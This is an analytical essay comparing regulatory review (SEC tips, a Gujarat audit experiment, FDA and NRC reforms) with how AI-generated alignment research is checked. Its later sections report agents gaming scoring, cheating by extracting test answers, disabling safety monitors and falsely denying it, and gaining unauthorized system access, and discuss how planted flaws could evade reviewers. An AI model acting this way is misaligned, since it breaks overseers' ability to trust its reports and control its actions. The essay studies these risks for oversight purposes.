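Regulators receive many tips that lead nowhere. Two people sent about 12,000 of the SEC's 27,000 tips in fiscal 2025. About 11% of the 27,000 concerned company disclosures and accounts, the subject closest to an auditor's work. The SEC can permanently ban people who keep filing baseless claims for awards, and it banned five that year.

At the NRC, an average of about 22% of reactor concerns proved justified from 2020 to 2024. That is a good rate for finding hidden problems, especially since some of the other concerns may have been true but too vague to check. But the work takes a lot of staff time. In 1996 the NRC expected to spend 53,000 staff hours on technical allegations, the equivalent of 38 full-time staff.

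Rewards don't seem to make the problem much worse. Dyck and colleagues found that weak shareholder lawsuits were slightly less common in health care, where whistleblowers can earn the most. Supporters of the False Claims Act also point to suits that the government declined to join, which might seem to be the weakest. These produced $2.29 billion in fiscal 2025, according to the advocacy group TAF Coalition's *Whistleblowers Had a Record Year in 2025*. But about $1.6 billion of that came from a single verdict against the drug maker Janssen. The company had appealed and the government had not collected the money, as TAF Coalition's *Fiscal Year 2025 Numbers at a Glance* notes.

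### Do rewards bypass internal channels?

Companies worry that employees will take problems straight to the government when a manager could have fixed them sooner. A reward based on the size of the sanctions could tempt someone to wait while a fraud grows. Paul Atkins, the SEC's chairman, has said the programme presents "perverse incentives", according to Jacobin.

The SEC's rules try to limit the temptation to wait before reporting. Employees don't have to report internally first, but doing so can increase their award, and an unreasonable delay can reduce it. In fiscal 2025 the SEC cut eight awards for delay and four because the whistleblower had taken part in the misconduct or profited from it. So some whistleblowers do wait, but only a minority of the people who received awards had them cut for delay.

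In earlier annual reports, the SEC said that roughly three-quarters or more of the insiders who won awards had first raised the problem at work or believed that their superiors already knew. That figure covers only people whose tips succeeded, and some of them may have spoken up internally because it would help their claim. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that the strongest federal protections for financial whistleblowers apply only to people who have reported to the SEC. An employee who tells only a manager therefore has weaker protection, which gives some employees a reason to go to the SEC first.

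Employees who don't trust their managers also go to regulators when there is no reward. At the St. Lucie nuclear plant in Florida, allegations to the NRC from people at the site jumped from 4 in 2023 to 20 in 2024. In June 2024, inspectors interviewed 12 people from four departments and concluded that they felt free to raise concerns. But many of the allegations came from the operations department, which runs the reactors. A separate team interviewed about 75 people there and found that most operators would not take a safety concern to their managers, because senior managers' behavior had discouraged them. Follow-up interviews in March 2025 found no new problems, and the NRC's *Reactor Allegations by CY Received* shows only three allegations about the plant that year.

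## Does it matter who pays and controls the reviewer?

Reporting a fraud may cause an employee to lose a job or an auditor to lose a client. Companies also pay for most of the FDA's drug review and most of the work of the NRC and the PCAOB, but they can't replace those bodies with friendlier ones. The president, Congress and the SEC have more control over them than the companies do. Since 2025 the Trump administration and the SEC have used that control to replace leaders, cut staff or budgets, and speed up reviews.

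### Who pays for each check

| Reviewer | Who pays | Approximate share | Can the company choose its reviewer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit firm | The issuer | All | Yes |
| PCAOB | Issuers and broker-dealers (firms that trade securities) | Nearly all, about nine-tenths of it from issuers | No |
| FDA drug programme | Drug makers, with taxpayers covering the rest | Two-thirds | No |
| NRC | Licensees and applicants, with taxpayers covering the rest | 85% | No |

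An issuer's audit committee hires the auditor and agrees the fee. Since 2002 the law has required this committee to consist of independent directors, so that managers don't pick the people who check their work. But the company still pays the auditor, and the committee can switch to another firm.

The FDA has charged drug makers user fees since 1992. In fiscal year 2026, the fee for an application with clinical data was about $4.7 million, whether or not the FDA approved the drug. Congress renews the fees every five years, after the FDA negotiates its review targets with the industry. The companies therefore have some influence over how fast the FDA works, though not over who reviews a particular drug.

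Through its annual fee rule, the NRC aims to recover about 100% of its costs, apart from some work that Congress excludes. Each operating reactor pays more than $5 million a year, and applicants generally pay more than $300 for each hour NRC staff spend on their case. Extra questions therefore cost the applicant money, but the NRC gains nothing by asking them, because Congress sets its budget.

### The Gujarat experiment

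The best evidence that an auditor's pay affects its honesty comes from a two-year experiment in the western Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). A court there had ordered highly polluting plants to hire private auditors, who measured pollution three times a year and reported to the state regulator.

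The system was strict on paper. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for a false report. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost about 40,000, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

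The researchers randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. One group went on hiring its own auditors. For the other, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
- They had engineering colleges repeat a random 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, they paid the most accurate half of the auditors 52,500 rupees per audit and the rest 35,000 or 40,000.

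Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit, often just below it. The changes cut that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked in both groups at the same time and reported more honestly under the new system, so the improvement did not come simply from hiring better auditors.

The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary), mostly because the dirtiest plants put less into the water. Capping a few extreme readings reduces this estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, which fits how the regulator enforced the rules. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of its actions against plants at over ten times the limit, but in less than 10% of those against plants just above it. Accurate reports seem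 to have changed a plant's behavior only where the regulator was likely to act on them.

The experiment can't show how much each change contributed. The bonuses probably helped, because auditors reported sharply higher pollution levels just as the bonuses began. Random assignment might have had little effect on its own, since a plant could still have bribed its assigned auditor.

### Would this work for financial audits?

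Issuers also choose and pay their auditors, but American audit firms have more to lose than the auditors in Gujarat. Investors can sue them, PCAOB inspectors read their files, and a big firm's reputation is valuable. But reputation isn't always enough to prevent a bad audit. Arthur Andersen was one of the best-known accounting firms when it approved Enron's accounts.

Financial audits are also harder to reassign and repeat. A new auditor needs time to learn a large company's books, so Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year. A laboratory can remeasure a factory's waste water in a day, but repeating a multinational's audit is expensive, so PCAOB inspectors read the auditor's working papers instead. They may therefore miss a bank balance that was false from the start.

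The experiment is therefore strong evidence that auditing can fail badly when clients choose the auditor and nobody checks the results. It is weaker evidence about how much American audits would improve under the same changes. The random repeat checks might be the easiest part to copy. A second team could write directly to a sample of an issuer's banks and customers and compare the replies with the auditor's file, a check that might have exposed Wirecard.

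### Do fees and deadlines make drug review worse?

The Gujarat auditors had to please the plants that hired them, but a drug maker can't choose a reviewer other than the FDA. Critics of user fees worry more about the deadlines that came with the fees. The fees paid for more reviewers, and in return the FDA agreed to decide most applications by a target date. The GAO reported in 2002 that the median approval time for standard drugs had fallen from about 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001.

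*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that the FDA approved many drugs in the last two months before the deadline. The odds that a company later withdrew one of these drugs for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high as for drugs approved at other times. Withdrawals are rare, so the estimate was very uncertain (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 27.8). FDA staff replied that they could not reproduce the result with the agency's own data. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter and colleagues, 2012) found a similar pattern.

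Rushed reviewers may well miss things, but drugs that take until the deadline may also be harder to review. The FDA has since given itself more time on drugs with a new active ingredient by counting the review period from the end of its 60-day check of the application.

Faster review also has benefits. *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008) estimated that the user-fee laws saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life by getting drugs to patients sooner, and that at most about 56,000 were lost to drugs later withdrawn for safety. The estimate of harm counts only harms serious enough to take a drug off the market, so it could miss drugs that stayed on sale but didn't work. Even so, the benefits of the extra reviewers and faster decisions probably outweighed the harm.

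### Executive Order 14300

President Trump signed Executive Order 14300 on May 23, 2025. It required the NRC to set deadlines of 18 months for deciding on a new reactor and 12 months for deciding whether an existing one could keep running, and to revise its regulations wholesale, with final rules by November 23, 2026. When the NRC regulates reactors, it must now consider safety as well as nuclear power's benefits to the economy and national security, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Directs Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*.

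In March 2026 the NRC expected to meet the November deadline (Nuclear News, *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline*, 2026). The NRC (2026) reported that by May it had finished only 5 of 27 planned rules. In September its chairman, Ho Nieh, said the work would run "well into next year" (Murphy, *US nuclear regulator's overhaul of rules to run well into 2027*, 2026).

The table lists the main rules. The expected dates come from the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026), which the think tank last updated on September 1.

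| Subject of the rule | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Legal procedures, expiry dates for old rules, freedom of information | Final, November 2025 to March 2026 |
| Mandatory licensing hearings | Final, April 2026 |
| Fees for 2026 | Final, June 2026 |
| Use of Energy and War Department reactor data | Final, October 2026 |
| Hearings that a project's opponents request | Final, October 2026 |
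| Narrower role for the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards | NRC issued a direct final rule, November 2026 |
| Security, microreactors | Expected January 2027 |
| Environmental reviews, radiation protection | Expected February 2027 |
| Reactor licensing, oversight and siting | Expected February 2027 |

The NRC therefore met its deadline mostly for procedural rules and missed it for the rules that most affect safety. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) describes the rule on other departments' data as the first major change to reactor regulations under the order. After receiving 136 comment submissions, the NRC clarified in the final rule that applicants remain responsible for meeting all NRC requirements. Newsroom America also reported that, under the new hearing rule, the NRC aims to settle most disputes in about a year and the simplest in about six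 months.

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards will now focus on safety-significant issues, such as those raised by "truly novel or noteworthy" designs. The committee's chairman supported the change, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300* lists the rule under a blunter title, as a "rescission" of the committee's functions.

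The White House has also gained more direct control over the NRC. In June 2025 Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner, who said the president had given no cause. The White House's regulatory office now reviews NRC rules before the agency proposes them and again before it finalizes them. Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) put the average review at 70 days, while the public gets an average of 30 days to comment.

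### The PCAOB's new board

The SEC has been able to remove PCAOB members at will since 2010, when the Supreme Court struck down the requirement that it have a good reason. SEC chairmen of both parties have since used this power, replacing the whole board in 2017 and most of it in 2021, so it was not unusual for the SEC to give four of the five seats to new members in 2026. George Botic kept the fifth seat. One of the four was already empty because Erica Williams had stepped down as chair in July 2025 at the SEC chairman's request. *PCAOB swears in new board member* (Hagy, 2026) reports that the last of the new members, Kyle Hauptman, took office in August.

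The budget cuts are more of a break with recent years. The SEC reduced the PCAOB's budget from $399.7 million in 2025 to $362.1 million in 2026 and cut the chairman's salary by about half. Umesh (2026) reported in *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027* that in November the new board approved $350 million for 2027. The SEC makes the final decision on that budget, which would be 12% lower than in 2025 but about the same as in 2023, before adjusting for inflation.

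The board is also changing what the PCAOB does. In August it planned to close the Office of the Investor Advocate, according to *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (Cohn, 2026). Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules* reported that the board also proposed dropping a requirement that the largest audit firms hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality control. The new board had final say over the 2025 inspection reports, so the low deficiency rates in them may not show that these changes are safe.

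### Staff losses at the FDA

In March 2025 the health department announced it would cut about 3,500 of the FDA's roughly 20,000 jobs. It promised to spare reviewers and inspectors, but both depend on other staff, such as those who arrange foreign inspections and track deadlines. The drug centre also had five different heads in 2025.

The FDA still approved 46 new drugs that year, compared with 50 in 2024. So the losses did not stop reviews, but the number of approvals can't show whether reviewers had time to check the data properly.

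User fees give the FDA some protection from budget cuts. It can collect drug fees only if it also spends a minimum amount of taxpayers' money on drug review, so a government that cut this spending below the minimum would lose the industry's money as well.

### The case for faster review

Reformers argue that regulators get the blame for a bad approval but seldom for a good product that arrives late or never. According to the White House, only two American reactors begun since 1978 have entered commercial operation. Without new reactors, power companies burn more coal and gas, and the pollution kills people. Review is also expensive. NuScale said it spent more than $500 million preparing its first application for a small reactor.

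They also want the depth of review to depend on the risk. A microreactor contains far less radioactive material than a large plant, so an accident could do less damage. A reactor that has run well for 40 years has fewer unknowns than a new design. The NRC finished its review of the Robinson plant's licence renewal in under 12 months, its fastest ever, and renewed the licences of 18 reactors in the first year under the order. Spending less time on familiar questions gives the agency more time for difficult ones.

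Supporters of political control add that voters can't remove an NRC commissioner or a PCAOB member, so somebody who answers to voters should be able to change these bodies if they become slow or wasteful.

### The case against

Critics reply that when a regulator feels responsible for a company's costs, it may accept weaker evidence. The NRC's inspector general thought this had happened at Davis-Besse, even though no one had ordered the agency to consider the economic benefits of nuclear power. Commissioners who can lose their jobs for disagreeing with the president may also hesitate to reject a project the president wants.

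Low-risk cases are also hard to identify in advance. San Onofre's replacement steam generators looked routine, but their design flaw closed the plant. If the NRC sends only novel designs to its advisory committee, someone must first recognize which designs are novel. The committee has been useful on new designs. For example, it pointed out the shortage of stability data for the Clinch River reactor.

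The NRC is also rewriting its rules while it handles new applications and cuts inspections. Its main licensing proposal ran to 553 pages, according to *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026), and the public had about six weeks to comment. If safety gets worse, the agency will struggle to work out which change caused it.

The reformers' case is strongest for licence renewals, where the NRC has decades of operating records to check, and weakest for new designs. A deadline is also less dangerous if the reviewer can still refuse when time runs out. The FDA regularly refuses applications with complete response letters. In 2022 the NRC rejected an application from the reactor company Oklo for leaving out important safety information, but it hasn't yet faced a similar choice under the new deadlines.

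## Who checks AI-generated alignment research today?

Developers do most of the checking themselves, often with the same family of AI systems that did the research. The FDA can refuse to approve a drug and the NRC can refuse to license a reactor, but a developer doesn't need any US agency's approval before using or selling a frontier model. Outside reviewers take part only when the developer invites them, and they mostly examine the developer's conclusions about risk, not the alignment experiments behind them.

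### How much AI systems do

Some of the most detailed public figures come from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer added eight times as much code per day to the company's software as in 2024, because Claude wrote much of it. Anthropic warned that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since it measures the quantity of code, not its quality. In August the company reported that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

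These figures cover the whole company, so they don't show how much of its alignment research Claude does. Two experiments give a better idea of what AI systems can do in that field.

In April 2026 Anthropic set nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to work on using a weak AI model to train a stronger one. The problem stands in for a future in which people must supervise systems more capable than themselves. The Decoder explained that a score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, and 1 meant it reached its own full ability. Two human researchers got to 0.23 in seven days. Anthropic reported that after five more days the Claude copies had reached 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000.

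The result looked less impressive after people checked it. The agents had gamed the scoring in ways Anthropic's researchers had not anticipated, and The Decoder reported that the gain vanished in production.

### Fixing ten alignment failures

In a later and broader experiment, Anthropic asked Claude to fix ten kinds of misbehavior in other AI models, such as deception, privacy violations and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Claude worked on one at a time. It searched the literature, proposed a training method and data, trained a model, tested it and tried again. Anthropic scored each method by how much of the "safety gap" it closed:

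share of gap closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score)

For example, a model whose score on tests of deception rises from 60 to 94 out of 100 has gained 34 of the 40 missing points, or 85%.

Claude closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the type of misbehavior. On deception it averaged 85%, while six experienced human researchers averaged 20%. Anthropic acknowledges that the comparison is lopsided, because the researchers had at most eight hours and couldn't test and revise their ideas. Claude's best method scored 20% better than the best human proposal, a much smaller lead than the one between the averages.

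In one run on deception, Claude made more than 150 attempts. The best of 150 attempts may have scored well partly by luck, as with the sponsor that measured 20 outcomes and reported one. To check for this, Anthropic tried the best methods on tests Claude had not seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger, and they still worked. Anthropic also had Claude Sonnet 5 fix an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released version, which had gone through the company's normal alignment training. But Anthropic did not test whether the improvements would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

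AI systems also did much of the checking. One agent read all the methods before they ran to make sure each one followed the rules. Claude Opus 4.8 then read about 1,600 transcripts of the research agents' work and found attempts to cheat in 39 (2.4%). Anthropic had recently learned that Claude could cheat by extracting the test answers from a remote server or by cherry-picking results. Anthropic thinks this monitoring caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8's misbehavior still tends to show in its written reasoning, but warns that this might not be true of future models.

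The 2.4% includes only the cheating that the monitor detected. If it detected half of the cheating, the real number of transcripts would be 78. To find out how much it missed, people would have to read a sample of the transcripts it cleared, and Anthropic's announcement doesn't report such a check. The monitor was a Claude model, so shared errors are possible here too.

### The agent that denied removing a monitor

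In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed two cases in which its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring during ordinary programming work (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). In one, on October 3, an agent working on a repair switched off automatic alerts to OpenAI's security team. It had earlier been told not to send messages while searching the company's chat app, and it treated that as a reason to suppress the alerts.

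OpenAI discovered the other case on October 6. An agent was moving a program and removed its monitor to match the code it was using as a template, then told its user that it had not. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026), OpenAI had seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off. The company said the behavior might be "benign" over-persistence, but that it did not yet have a satisfying explanation.

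Whatever the cause, a programmer who relied on the agent's answer would have believed the monitor was still running. A research agent's summary of its own work, like a manager's signed letter to an auditor, is weak evidence until someone checks it against the code, data and logs.

### What developers publish

Developers usually publish a system card or similar safety overview with each model they release, summarizing its tests and safeguards. For example, OpenAI disclosed in its overview of GPT-6 Astra that the model had reached the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. It also described new precautions inside the company, including an alignment evaluation before internal use.

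Anthropic also publishes risk reports, which argue that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The *Risk Report* (2026), from August, covers both released and unreleased models. Its case on misalignment rests on eight main claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. Claude reviews the assessment in one section. Anthropic recognizes the danger of relying on Claude for safety research. Its report on an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, gave altered safety research results as an example of how a model could raise the risk of later harm.

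Developers also publish incident reports, but they can only report the incidents they find. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' computer systems during security tests. An AI agent had searched about 141,000 transcripts for such cases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth incident. The company came across them in August while gathering material for an outside review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

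The company also decides whether to tell the public. OpenAI did not disclose that its agents were writing to outside websites until researchers found roughly 17,000 posts on a little-used German software wiki, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). It then promised to publish a framework for reporting misaligned behavior. OpenAI was more open about its agents' July break-in at Hugging Face, another AI company. It published a technical report showing that it had missed or failed to act on several warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

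Developers keep much of the underlying evidence private. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons: some of it could help malicious people, and some, such as details of training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic's answer is to show the evidence to outside evaluators and let them publish their conclusions.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports since 2025. For its first review, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR saw unredacted drafts of Anthropic's report, which covered the risk that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 would take harmful actions on their own.

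METR published its most critical review, METR (2026), in May. Anthropic had argued, partly based on a staff survey, that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR thought the survey provided little evidence because the sample was too small and the answer options too coarse. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the review did not apply to Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that already existed.

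METR reviewed two parts of the August report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the part on misalignment using only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither.

METR got much more access for the part on automated research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes what METR saw between August 12 and October 29. Anthropic supplied test scores for unreleased models and internal measurements from training, and let METR interview researchers, but Anthropic could turn down individual requests. METR did not ask for or receive access to try the unreleased models itself.

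The main disagreement was about how close Anthropic had come to doubling the speed of its research. The public report put the increase at "not yet" a factor of 2. The private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and said this was more likely too high than too low, though the true figure could plausibly be above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

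METR also made its own estimate, and most of its team concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The main analysis of test scores gave a factor of 1.9, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable assumptions gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9. The evidence is too uncertain to show that Anthropic's figure was wrong, but the figure sounded more certain in the public version than in the private one.

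Readers can't check much of this for themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers, which is a reasonable concern because publishing it could accelerate the race between companies. METR was allowed to say where a redaction mattered, but it acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment more than was ideal.

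In October Anthropic gave METR access similar to an employee's. Six METR staff now have workspace at Anthropic's offices, company equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They resemble the NRC's resident inspectors, except that they are there by agreement and Anthropic can still require some redactions. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially, so it is trying to avoid the conflict of interest that the Gujarat auditors had.

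METR's reviews test Anthropic's claims about risk and the speed of research. They don't repeat alignment experiments such as the one on deception, so a fabricated result in one of those could still go undetected.

### Government testing and the law

The main government testers in Britain and the United States are the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both have relied on voluntary agreements with developers. They mostly test how models behave rather than check whether a developer's research records are accurate.

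Those tests can still reveal serious problems. AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access deliberately enabled. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Transformer reported that during AISI's tests of GPT-6 Astra, the model often considered that its surroundings might be simulated. A model that suspects it is being tested may behave differently outside the test.

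The law requires some disclosure, and it protects some of the people who might report a false result.

| | What developers must disclose | Protection for whistleblowers |
|---|---|---|
| California, since January 2026 | Large developers publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model, and send the state summaries of risks from internal use. Critical incidents go to the state within 15 days, or to an authority within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. | Covers employees who handle serious safety risks. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel. |
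| New York, from January 2027 | Large developers publish a safety framework and report safety incidents within 72 hours. | The AI law adds none, but the state's general labor law applies. |
| European Union | Developers of the most powerful models assess their risks and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. Much of the evidence stays confidential. | EU whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. |

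The AI Office has the strongest inspection powers. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, test models itself and seek fines for violations. None of the three laws requires an outsider to repeat a developer's alignment experiments, and none provides for whistleblower rewards like the SEC's.

California treats a model's deception of its developer to get around monitoring as a critical incident only if the deception materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. A developer could reasonably conclude that a case like the false denial at OpenAI doesn't meet that threshold. California also forbids developers to make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. An employee who knew that a company had published a safety result it had invented would therefore have a violation to report, but an employee who only thought the checking was careless might not.

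## Which review features would carry over to AI-generated alignment research?

Features that depend on good records would carry over well, because a developer can log everything its AI systems do and a reviewer can often repeat their experiments. Features that depend on knowing what to measure would carry over badly, because researchers have not agreed on a measurement that shows whether an AI model will act as people intend. In contrast, the FDA can ask whether patients live longer, and the NRC can ask whether fuel cladding stays below 2,200°F.

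### Records and reruns

Reanalysis works at the FDA because sponsors submit each patient's data in a standard format, and inspectors can compare it with hospital records. AI research could produce much more complete data than a drug trial. A developer can save every instruction an agent received, every program it wrote, every experiment it ran and every answer the tested model gave. If something is missing, the developer can often rerun the experiment, whereas FDA reviewers could not rerun the MDMA trials to find out how often the drug caused euphoria.

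If the developer has kept the model, code, data and random numbers from an experiment, a reviewer can repeat it almost exactly, so a made-up result will usually fail to reappear. Reruns can also be cheap. Anthropic's project with nine copies of Claude cost about $18,000, far less than a clinical trial. Other experiments would cost much more. Carlsmith's 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* gives the example of testing which forms of pre-training (the first and usually most expensive stage of building a model) produce models that secretly pursue their own aims.

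An exact rerun also repeats any mistake in the experiment. If the scoring program counts evasive answers as honest, it will do so again. To catch this error, the reviewer has to read the program or design a different test of the same claim.

The logs may not be trustworthy either. Unlike hospital records, which come from people outside the sponsor, a developer's logs come from its own computers. OpenAI's agents have also switched off monitoring during ordinary work. Research agents should therefore be unable to edit the logs of their own experiments, and reviewers should test whether the agents can.

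### The missing endpoint

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) explains why alignment is hard to measure. Nobody can safely put a powerful model in a position to cause a disaster and watch what it does, so researchers use indirect measures, such as tests of honesty, experiments on models they have deliberately made misaligned, and probes of a model's internal activity. Somebody then has to judge what the results imply about the model whose safety is in question.

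These measures resemble the surrogate endpoints in drug trials, such as the amyloid plaque that aducanumab cleared. But researchers could later test another amyloid drug, lecanemab, by measuring how fast patients declined. No equivalent trial would be safe for an AI model that might cause a catastrophe.

Even the indirect measures are unreliable. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) points out that AI evaluations often fail to measure what their designers intend and that experts disagree about which risks matter most.

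A result may also not hold for a more capable model. Reactor engineers have a similar difficulty when they test a safety code on a small copy of a reactor, but a capable model, unlike a reactor, might behave differently because it detects signs of a test. Anthropic's tests of its best training methods on larger models are useful evidence, but they can't show how a model that is better at hiding its intentions will behave.

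Careful review matters more if AI systems do most of the research. Under one common plan, each generation of AI helps show that the next is safe. If reviewers miss a serious error at one step, a misaligned model could do the safety research for all later generations. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this could happen even if no AI system is trying to deceive anyone.

Carlsmith is more hopeful, because some alignment research is much easier to check than the rest. Some of it aims to improve a number, such as how often a model lies on a test. Much of it resembles ordinary science, with experiments and arguments about what the results mean, and people have a good record of judging that kind of work. Conceptual research, such as working out which threats to worry about, is the hardest to check because people can do little except think and argue about it. Carlsmith wants to automate the experimental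 work first and use it to find better ways of checking the conceptual work. Companies also need to check AI-generated research in biology and other fields, so they have a commercial reason to solve part of the problem.

In the online discussion of *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, one reader objected that a reviewer can't confirm that nothing is missing. A person can usually check whether a gap that an AI system points out in a paper is real, but learns much less if the system finds no gaps. Carlsmith replied that the same problem arises in other research that companies want to automate, so it doesn't show that alignment is especially hard, at least if the AI system isn't withholding ideas on purpose.

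Bowkis and colleagues reply, persuasively, that in most fields later experiments or practical failures expose mistakes that reviewers missed, whereas in alignment that failure could be the disaster itself. But their disagreement with Carlsmith is smaller than it looks, since Carlsmith agrees that combining many experiments into an overall judgement of risk is partly conceptual work. Reviewers could probably check whether a training method made a model lie less on a particular test, but they would find it much harder to check a developer's conclusion that the model is safe.

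### How many studies should a reviewer rerun?

Suppose a developer's AI systems produce 10,000 alignment studies. If a person needed a working day to check each one, the job would take about 40 years. The reviewer could instead rerun a random sample. If 1% of the studies are flawed, and a rerun always exposes a flaw, the chance of finding at least one flawed study in a sample of n is:

1 − 0.99ⁿ

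If 1% of results are flawed, a random sample of 299 has a 95% chance of including at least one flawed result. If each rerun cost $18,000, rerunning the sample would cost about $5.4 million, a little more than the FDA's fee for one drug application. The same sample is much less likely to include a flawed result when flaws are rarer.

| Flawed studies among 10,000 | Chance that 299 random reruns find at least one |
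|---|---|
| 100 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 1 | 3% |

To have a 95% chance of finding a single flawed study, the reviewer would have to rerun 9,500 of them.

A large drug trial can often do without one bad hospital's data, but an AI developer's safety case might depend on a single study showing that its monitors catch most cheating. If that study is wrong, 9,999 other studies may not make up for it.

Random reruns are a good way to estimate how often studies are wrong, and they discourage carelessness because any study might be chosen. To find a decisive flaw, the reviewer should start with the safety conclusion, identify the studies it depends on, and check them all. Auditors similarly sample by dollars, which ensures that they pick the largest invoices. If the conclusion depends on 40 studies, checking all 40 takes much less work than rerunning 299 at random and is far more likely to find a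 decisive flaw.

Somebody still has to choose the right 40 studies. Bowkis and colleagues warn that if an AI agent picks them, the reviewer has to trust the agent's judgement about what matters. The reviewer can reduce this risk by choosing independently and comparing the two lists.

Deliberate flaws are harder to find than accidental ones because a person or AI system that plants them will avoid the places reviewers usually look. KPMG used stolen inspection lists to repair the audits it knew inspectors would read. Reviewers should therefore choose studies only after the work is finished, keep their choices secret and add some random picks to the targeted ones. They also need checks other than reruns, because rerunning a test designed to mislead will give the same misleading answer.

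Financial auditors have a weak record of catching deliberate fraud. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) concludes that auditors of AI companies should either say openly which kinds of deception they can't rule out or get unusually deep access and do much more testing.

### Reviewers who use the same AI

Reviewers would need AI tools to get through thousands of studies. The NRC's own codes are a weaker check when they were developed from the same earlier code as a company's, as TRACE and TRACG were. This problem could be worse for AI reviewers, because two copies of one model are identical and even models from different companies are trained on much of the same text.

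Shared errors also make a large body of research less convincing than it looks. Suppose a model is misaligned, and each of ten studies has a 20% chance of missing this. If the studies are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is 0.2¹⁰, or about 1 in 10 million. But if there is also a 5% chance that all ten rely on the same false assumption and so miss the problem, the total chance that they all miss it rises to about 5%. A hundred more studies with the same assumption wouldn't reduce it.

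Human readers would catch some of what an AI reviewer misses, but AI systems make some mistakes that people don't expect. For example, Bowkis and colleagues describe an agent that puts a test for hidden aims in a file called "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. Training on human feedback also tends to remove the errors people notice and leave the rest. These points are mostly argued rather than measured. To measure the problem, Bowkis and colleagues suggest that one team hide errors in a collection of papers while another tries to find them with AI help.

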